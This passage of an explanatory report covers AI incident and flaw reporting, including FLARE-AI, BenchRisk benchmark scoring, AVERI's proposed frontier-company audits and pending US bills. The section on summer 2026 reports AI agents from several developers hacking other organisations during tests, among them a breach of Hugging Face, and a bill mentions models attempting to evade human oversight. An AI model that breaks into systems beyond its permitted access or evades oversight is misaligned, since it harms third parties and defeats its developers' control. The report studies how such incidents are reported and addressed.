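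Part of the criticism applies to records of harm like McGregor's own. The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 fields, and none of them covers the attacker or the weaknesses the attacker exploited. A company could learn from such a record who was harmed, but not how to defend itself.

The CVE list of software vulnerabilities has the opposite limitation. It works because a typical software bug is in a specific piece of code that somebody can repair. The known weaknesses of AI models are much more general. Almost any model can give a wrong answer if an attacker alters its input in the right way, so recording that one more model has this weakness adds little. Bieringer and colleagues would rather collect evidence of which weaknesses attackers exploit in practice. Testers can't try every possible input, and they could use this evidence to decide where to start.

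It also affects the timing of disclosure, because a deadline for repairing a weakness makes little sense if nobody knows how to repair it. The paper proposes "disclosure datasets", which are collections of harmful inputs that organisations gather and share in batches. Everyone can then use the same material to strengthen their systems, and providers have time to take other precautions, such as restricting access. Sharing in batches takes less work than handling each case separately, but a batch could still help attackers if defences remain weak when it is released.

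Confidentiality is harder to deal with, because an outsider may need the model or its data to verify a report, and the company wants to keep these secret. Bieringer and colleagues suggest identifying the cause and reproducing the failure on an independent public model. One of their examples is an input that makes a language model repeat sensitive training data. Other developers could then check their own systems without seeing the original one. The method depends on finding the right cause, which they concede may be impossible.

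They want an independent organisation to receive confidential reports, check these substitute demonstrations and publish the results without identifying the source. They argue against relying on a national government, citing the 2025 scare over MITRE's funding for the CVE list. They also consider insurers, but prefer a body with no stake in the data. They don't settle who would pay for the organisation, but expect the need for it to grow with AI agents, which use other software with little supervision and may combine several models, making it harder to work out which component failed.

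### FLARE-AI

The most concrete result of the 2025 proposal so far is an open-source website for writing one flaw report and sending it to many recipients. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, describes the system. The paper has four lead authors and names McGregor among six "top contributors".

The group began by comparing 12 existing reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the AIID. Only three, including the AIID, allowed anonymous reports. One OpenAI form had seven fields, while MITRE's form for attacks on AI had 53. Most forms had a field for the model's name but not for details such as whether the reporter had used it through the company's website or inside another product. Developers said they needed this information to find the fault.

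Between June and August 2025, the group consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who report flaws wanted a short form, and the organisations that receive reports wanted more detail. As a compromise, FLARE-AI requires only six fields but offers up to 30, showing the optional ones only where they are relevant. People filing a report first state whether harm has already happened and whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw. The site uses their answers to classify the report as an incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. A further question covers child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence. If the answer is yes, the site directs the person to the proper authorities and does not accept the report.

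FLARE-AI produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the systems involved. The reporter chooses which of them should get it, or downloads the file and sends it privately. The site doesn't keep a central store of reports, so attackers have less to steal, but somebody else must do the long-term tracking.

The ICML paper describes automatic delivery to a choice of dozens of organisations. On 1 July 2026, however, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, called the launch version a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, it produced a list of recipients and a file to download. No announcement of automatic delivery to the rest appears to have followed. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken.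 Here’s How to Fix It*, still argued that researchers had no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about methods of bypassing their safeguards.

One of the connections is to the CERT Coordination Center, a long-established group at Carnegie Mellon that helps software makers handle vulnerabilities. Its experts review the reports they receive and, when warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also issue CVE numbers. This is slightly at odds with the argument of *Mind the Gap*. An experienced coordinator can get a report to the right people, but a CVE number won't help them much if the weakness is common to nearly all models and has no known fix.

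There is also no good evidence yet that FLARE-AI increases reporting or leads to faster repairs. Security researchers tried early versions by filing reports on flaws they had already found, and Longpre and colleagues used their comments to improve the form. The group leaves measuring the system's effects to future work.

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence PBC, thinks the system could be useful, but that such schemes often face a flood of minor reports and need backing from a credible organisation. Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, suggests that a bill in Congress could provide some of that backing. Members of the FLARE-AI group consulted on the bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), which three representatives from both parties introduced on 18 June. The House Science Committee's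 *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* explains that the bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to run a national reporting programme with common definitions and a database. Participation would be voluntary, so companies could still keep their flaws private.

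## Benchmarks, company audits and unshared incident records, since 2025

A flaw report compares what an AI system does with what its maker says about it, which often includes benchmark scores. A benchmark is a set of test questions with a method for marking the answers. Researchers mostly write benchmarks to compare models, but a bank choosing a chatbot wants to know whether a good score means the product is safe for its customers. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, October 2025) introduced BenchRisk, a method for judging whether a benchmark can support that kind of decision.

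The group read the public documentation of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead its users, along with 196 remedies. The list began with problems that came up in 2024 while MLCommons, an industry association that develops tests for AI, was building a safety benchmark.

BenchRisk scores each benchmark on five dimensions. Correctness concerns bias in the results, and consistency concerns random variation. Comprehensiveness is whether the questions cover everything the benchmark claims to measure, intelligibility is whether users will understand the results, and longevity is whether the score will still be meaningful once developers have had time to train their models on the test.

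### How BenchRisk scores a benchmark

Each way a benchmark can mislead users gets a severity between 0 and 1, based on expert judgment. Its likelihood starts at 1, the worst case, and its risk is the severity multiplied by the likelihood. Each remedy that the benchmark's developers have adopted reduces the severity, the likelihood or both, and the benchmark earns points equal to the risk removed.

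For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can keep adjusting a model until it passes. BenchRisk gives this problem a severity of 0.8 and an initial likelihood of 1.0, so the initial risk is 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8. AILuminate, the later version of the MLCommons safety benchmark, restricts testing on demand, which the experts thought would cut the likelihood by 0.7. That lowers the risk to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and AILuminate scores the difference, 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, has no such restriction and scores 0. If AILuminate adopted a second remedy that halved the remaining likelihood, the risk would fall to 0.12, adding only 0.12 points.

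BenchRisk adds up the points in each dimension and converts them to a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means that the benchmark has dealt with all the known risk. These are five of the 26 results:

| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate (chatbot safety) | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI, private version (abstract puzzles) | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 61 |
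| BBQ (social bias) | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 | 49 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11 | 41 | 52 | 37 | 61 | 40 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 0 | 42 | 31 | 79 | 37 | 38 |

Longevity was by far the weakest dimension. Apart from AILuminate and the private version of ARC-AGI, no benchmark scored above 28, and six scored zero. Academics usually publish their test data so that others can repeat the work, but this also lets developers train on the data. Comprehensiveness was poor too: 16 benchmarks defined their task too broadly to cover properly and did nothing about it. Authors can easily fix this by making narrower claims.

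The longevity scores reward keeping questions secret, which is awkward for McGregor, who had earlier argued that developers should share safety data. Outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes. McGregor and colleagues accept this trade-off and don't want every research benchmark to follow their advice. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues instead for public safety benchmarks. If that means publishing the questions, BenchRisk's reasoning suggests somebody would have to keep replacing them.

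There is little direct evidence yet that benchmarks with high longevity scores stay useful longer. The group compared how quickly models improved on seven benchmarks and found the slowest progress on the private ARC-AGI test, but it says seven is far too few to draw conclusions. Even that test may no longer be useful. Its competitions allowed about 10,000 evaluations over four years, and its creators suspect that entrants ended up fitting their systems to the test.

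### What scores built on judgment can show

Five of the co-authors separately assessed BBQ to see whether their answers would match. All five agreed on 117 of the 196 remedies, and they split four to one on 33 and three to two on the other 46. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.53, which the researchers call moderate.

That is not very reassuring, because the reviewers were only deciding whether BBQ had adopted each remedy. The check covered just one benchmark and didn't test the more speculative numbers, such as the severity of 0.8 and the reduction of 0.7 in the example above. For the published scores, two reviewers discussed each benchmark until they agreed, which probably removed some careless errors. The difference between scores of 74 and 25 is likely to be meaningful, but a difference of a few points means little.

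AILuminate's first place also calls for some caution, because it shares an author with BenchRisk and many of the listed problems came from the effort to build it. A benchmark is likely to score well against problems that its developers listed while solving them. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may favour the benchmarks they examined early. However, the first MLCommons benchmark also shares an author with BenchRisk, and it averaged only 41.

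The researchers compared their results with BetterBench, an earlier assessment of benchmark quality, and found no significant relationship. They say the two measure different things, since benchmarks score higher on BetterBench when their authors make test data accessible. That may be right, but the comparison still gives BenchRisk no outside support. Nobody has yet shown that people make better decisions when they rely on benchmarks with higher BenchRisk scores, so for now BenchRisk is more convincing as a checklist for benchmark authors than as a ranking.

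McGregor and colleagues want benchmark authors to score their own benchmarks in future, because these authors know about practices they haven't published. They would not have to provide evidence. Self-scoring would make the scores better informed but easier to inflate, unless someone independent could check them.

### AVERI's proposal for auditing AI companies

McGregor left DSRI in March 2025 and co-founded AVERI, which is trying to establish that kind of independent checking for whole companies. Its executive director is Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported AVERI's public launch in January. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage suggests that auditors could apply BenchRisk to a company's internal tests and vouch for their quality without publishing the tests.

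*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the full proposal, which covers companies whose general-purpose AI is no more than a year behind the best available. McGregor is one of more than 40 authors, and the paper states that those other than Brundage do not necessarily endorse every claim.

The case for audits starts from the limits of public information. A company may publish a good safety result without giving the exact test conditions, or leave out a worse result. Some details must stay confidential because they would help thieves or attackers, and others mean little to non-experts. Financial auditors face a similar problem, and they handle it by examining private records and publishing a conclusion that investors can use.

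Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine AI companies as well as their models, because testing a public chatbot can't show whether staff are using a more dangerous model internally or whether managers ignored a warning. Auditors would look at security, computing hardware and how the company makes safety decisions. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

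Audits would come in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence a reader should have in the findings:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems. The paper recommends this as the starting point for all frontier companies.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more private information and a broader view of the company, so they depend less on its statements. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced companies.
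- AAL-3 would require auditors to take still less on trust. It is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

Suppose a company claims that it tests every model before employees can use it. In a low-level audit, the auditor might read the test reports the company supplies. With more access, the auditor could compare them with internal records and interview staff. Ruling out deception is much harder, because the auditor would also have to know that nobody had hidden a model or altered the records.

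The audited company would often pay the auditor, so the paper proposes several safeguards. Auditors would disclose financial ties and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable opinion. People moving between AI companies and auditors would have to wait before taking certain roles. The group also wants research into other ways of paying for audits, and a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. That body would be modelled on the American board that has supervised financial auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

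These rules would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because an auditor who needs next year's contract would still have a reason to be lenient. AVERI's own donors include an insurance business called the AI Underwriting Company and some current and former employees of frontier AI companies, and several AI developers have offered it free use of their models. Brundage discloses these ties and says that no donor provides most of the money.

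### From proposal to practice

AVERI staff helped write AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more demanding one that would settle practical matters, such as when auditors may see information about a model's training and whether they should use company laptops. AVERI's agenda includes standards for access and conflicts of interest, according to *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)*, a page from the research training programme MATS.

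At its launch, AVERI planned pilot audits with companies, though it doesn't intend to become a large auditing firm. It does not appear to have published a completed audit. Until it does, there is no good evidence of what an AAL-2 audit would cost, how much access companies would really allow, or whether the auditors would find anything the company had missed.

Illinois's governor signed a law on 7 July 2026 that will require large frontier developers to have third-party audits from 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. DLA Piper (2026) described it that month as the only American AI law with such a requirement. NetChoice, a technology trade association, objected that the auditors companies would have to hire under the bill don't exist, and that nobody has defined the standards they would apply.

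The objection about standards is partly valid. The law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and even *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which supports the law, says auditors need better methods and suggests that state agencies publish guidance. But firms have little reason to develop an auditing business before anyone has to buy audits. The delay until 2028 gives them some time, though AVERI and others will have to turn broad principles into procedures quickly.

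Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with third-party evaluators, but that people still questioned the science and the evaluators' independence. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, points out that companies still choose who assesses them, and proposes a central organisation to accredit and fund evaluators. This would address the payment problem more directly than AVERI's disclosure rules, provided the organisation's own funding came without conditions.

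### Why companies and governments don't share incidents

An auditor can only examine the records a company keeps, and McGregor has come to think that companies have good reasons not to keep them. In his June 2026 essay, he gives this as one reason the network of linked incident databases he hoped for has not formed.

Companies know the most about their own failures, but a detailed account of how a product hurt someone is also useful to anyone suing over it, and American courts can order a company to hand it over. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits pending its outcome. McGregor also mentions the settlement between Character.AI and the family of a teenager who died by suicide, and a growing number of product liability suits against OpenAI. Many companies still collect some of the same information in complaints,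 bug reports and reports of flaws, without calling it harm.

Governments face political resistance to collecting records of harmful products. These records can increase a company's legal liability, so powerful businesses have more reason to oppose them than reports of security weaknesses. Officials have collected security reports for decades, and companies generally accept this because the information helps them protect themselves. The United States collects data on harm from medicines and consumer goods but has no similar tradition for software.

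McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. He is working with Arcadia Impact on how to do this. He advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, label them clearly as such, and add other harms once they have the capacity.

### Would lawyers hide what the public needs?

If a chatbot gave several people dangerous advice about combining medicines, support staff might send the complaints to the company's lawyers, who would tell the engineers to make the chatbot refer such questions to a pharmacist. The next version would be safer, but other developers would learn nothing, the public wouldn't know how many people were hurt, and the engineers might not know enough about the original cases to tell whether their fix would have prevented them.

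The arrangement may also protect companies less than they hope. American courts generally protect confidential requests for legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so sending a complaint to a lawyer doesn't make the complaint secret. If the arrangement did keep complaints secret, injured people would find it harder to prove their cases. Although lawsuits discourage companies from writing things down, they also give them a reason to prevent harm.

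McGregor tells corporate lawyers that AI products are broadly getting safer and that incident reporting is the best way to demonstrate it. But records that never leave the legal department can't show this to anyone else. An independent auditor could perhaps read them and confirm that the company investigates incidents and fixes the causes, although showing protected legal documents to an outsider can waive that protection. His advice is a sensible way to get companies to learn from their own failures, but it doesn't replace the shared record he set out to build in 2018.

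Starting with security also has a drawback. A security database would probably leave out the Dutch benefits scandal and the chatbots' invented court cases, because they involved no attacker. McGregor knows this and presents the narrow start as a political compromise. He and Kathrin Grosse had already argued in a piece for the OECD that security specialists and the wider safety community need different reporting methods. But governments may stop after building the security database, because the opposition to recording product harms will remain.

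### The break-ins of summer 2026

Taylor recounts that, soon after McGregor published his essay, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta systems were found to have hacked other organisations during tests. These cases don't fit neatly into either of McGregor's categories, because the hacked organisation sees a security incident while the developer sees a model that did something it shouldn't have in a test with inadequate safeguards. A report that covered only the stolen password or the unpatched server would miss much of the cause.

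Existing laws worked poorly in the best-known case, in which OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to GovAI, California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. The public learned of the summer's incidents from independent researchers, government testers and the companies involved.

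GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of serious incidents, rules on what data developers must preserve, and checks that developers make the fixes they promise. It proposes trying out safe harbors for companies that report early and candidly. Like McGregor's advice, this proposal addresses companies' fear of liability, but it protects them in return for reporting to someone outside the company. That seems better for the public, though lawmakers would have to decide how much protection to give without leaving victims with no remedy.

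Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, think rules for the largest developers will miss too much. New York's RAISE Act identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of such a model may never see what people do with it. Matias and Zhang would instead judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls. They would also collect reports from everyone in the supply chain. They warn that the RAISE Act gives some organisations reasons to avoid reporting, and that reports will be unreliable without common standards.

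### H.R. 9333 and its competitors

H.R. 9333, the flaw-reporting bill that members of the FLARE-AI group advised on, would help with those standards. McGregor likes that it defines a wide range of terms, from vulnerabilities to accidents and misuse, and begins with voluntary reports. As he suggested, it extends security practices to AI while allowing for other harms. It would not have forced any company to disclose the summer's break-ins. As introduced, it gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology three years to report to Congress and appears to provide no new money, according to a summary of the bill.

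A stricter competing bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), introduced a week later, would require companies to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them. According to PYMNTS, these include attempts by a model to evade human oversight. In the most serious cases, the department would have 48 hours to inform Congress. In July, two other representatives proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would combine incident reporting with independent audits and set heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

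None of them appears close to becoming law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). There is no sign that H.R. 9333 has had a floor vote since. In 2024, a committee approved a similar bill within five days of its introduction, but Open States' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* lists no action after that. H.R. 9333 will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.
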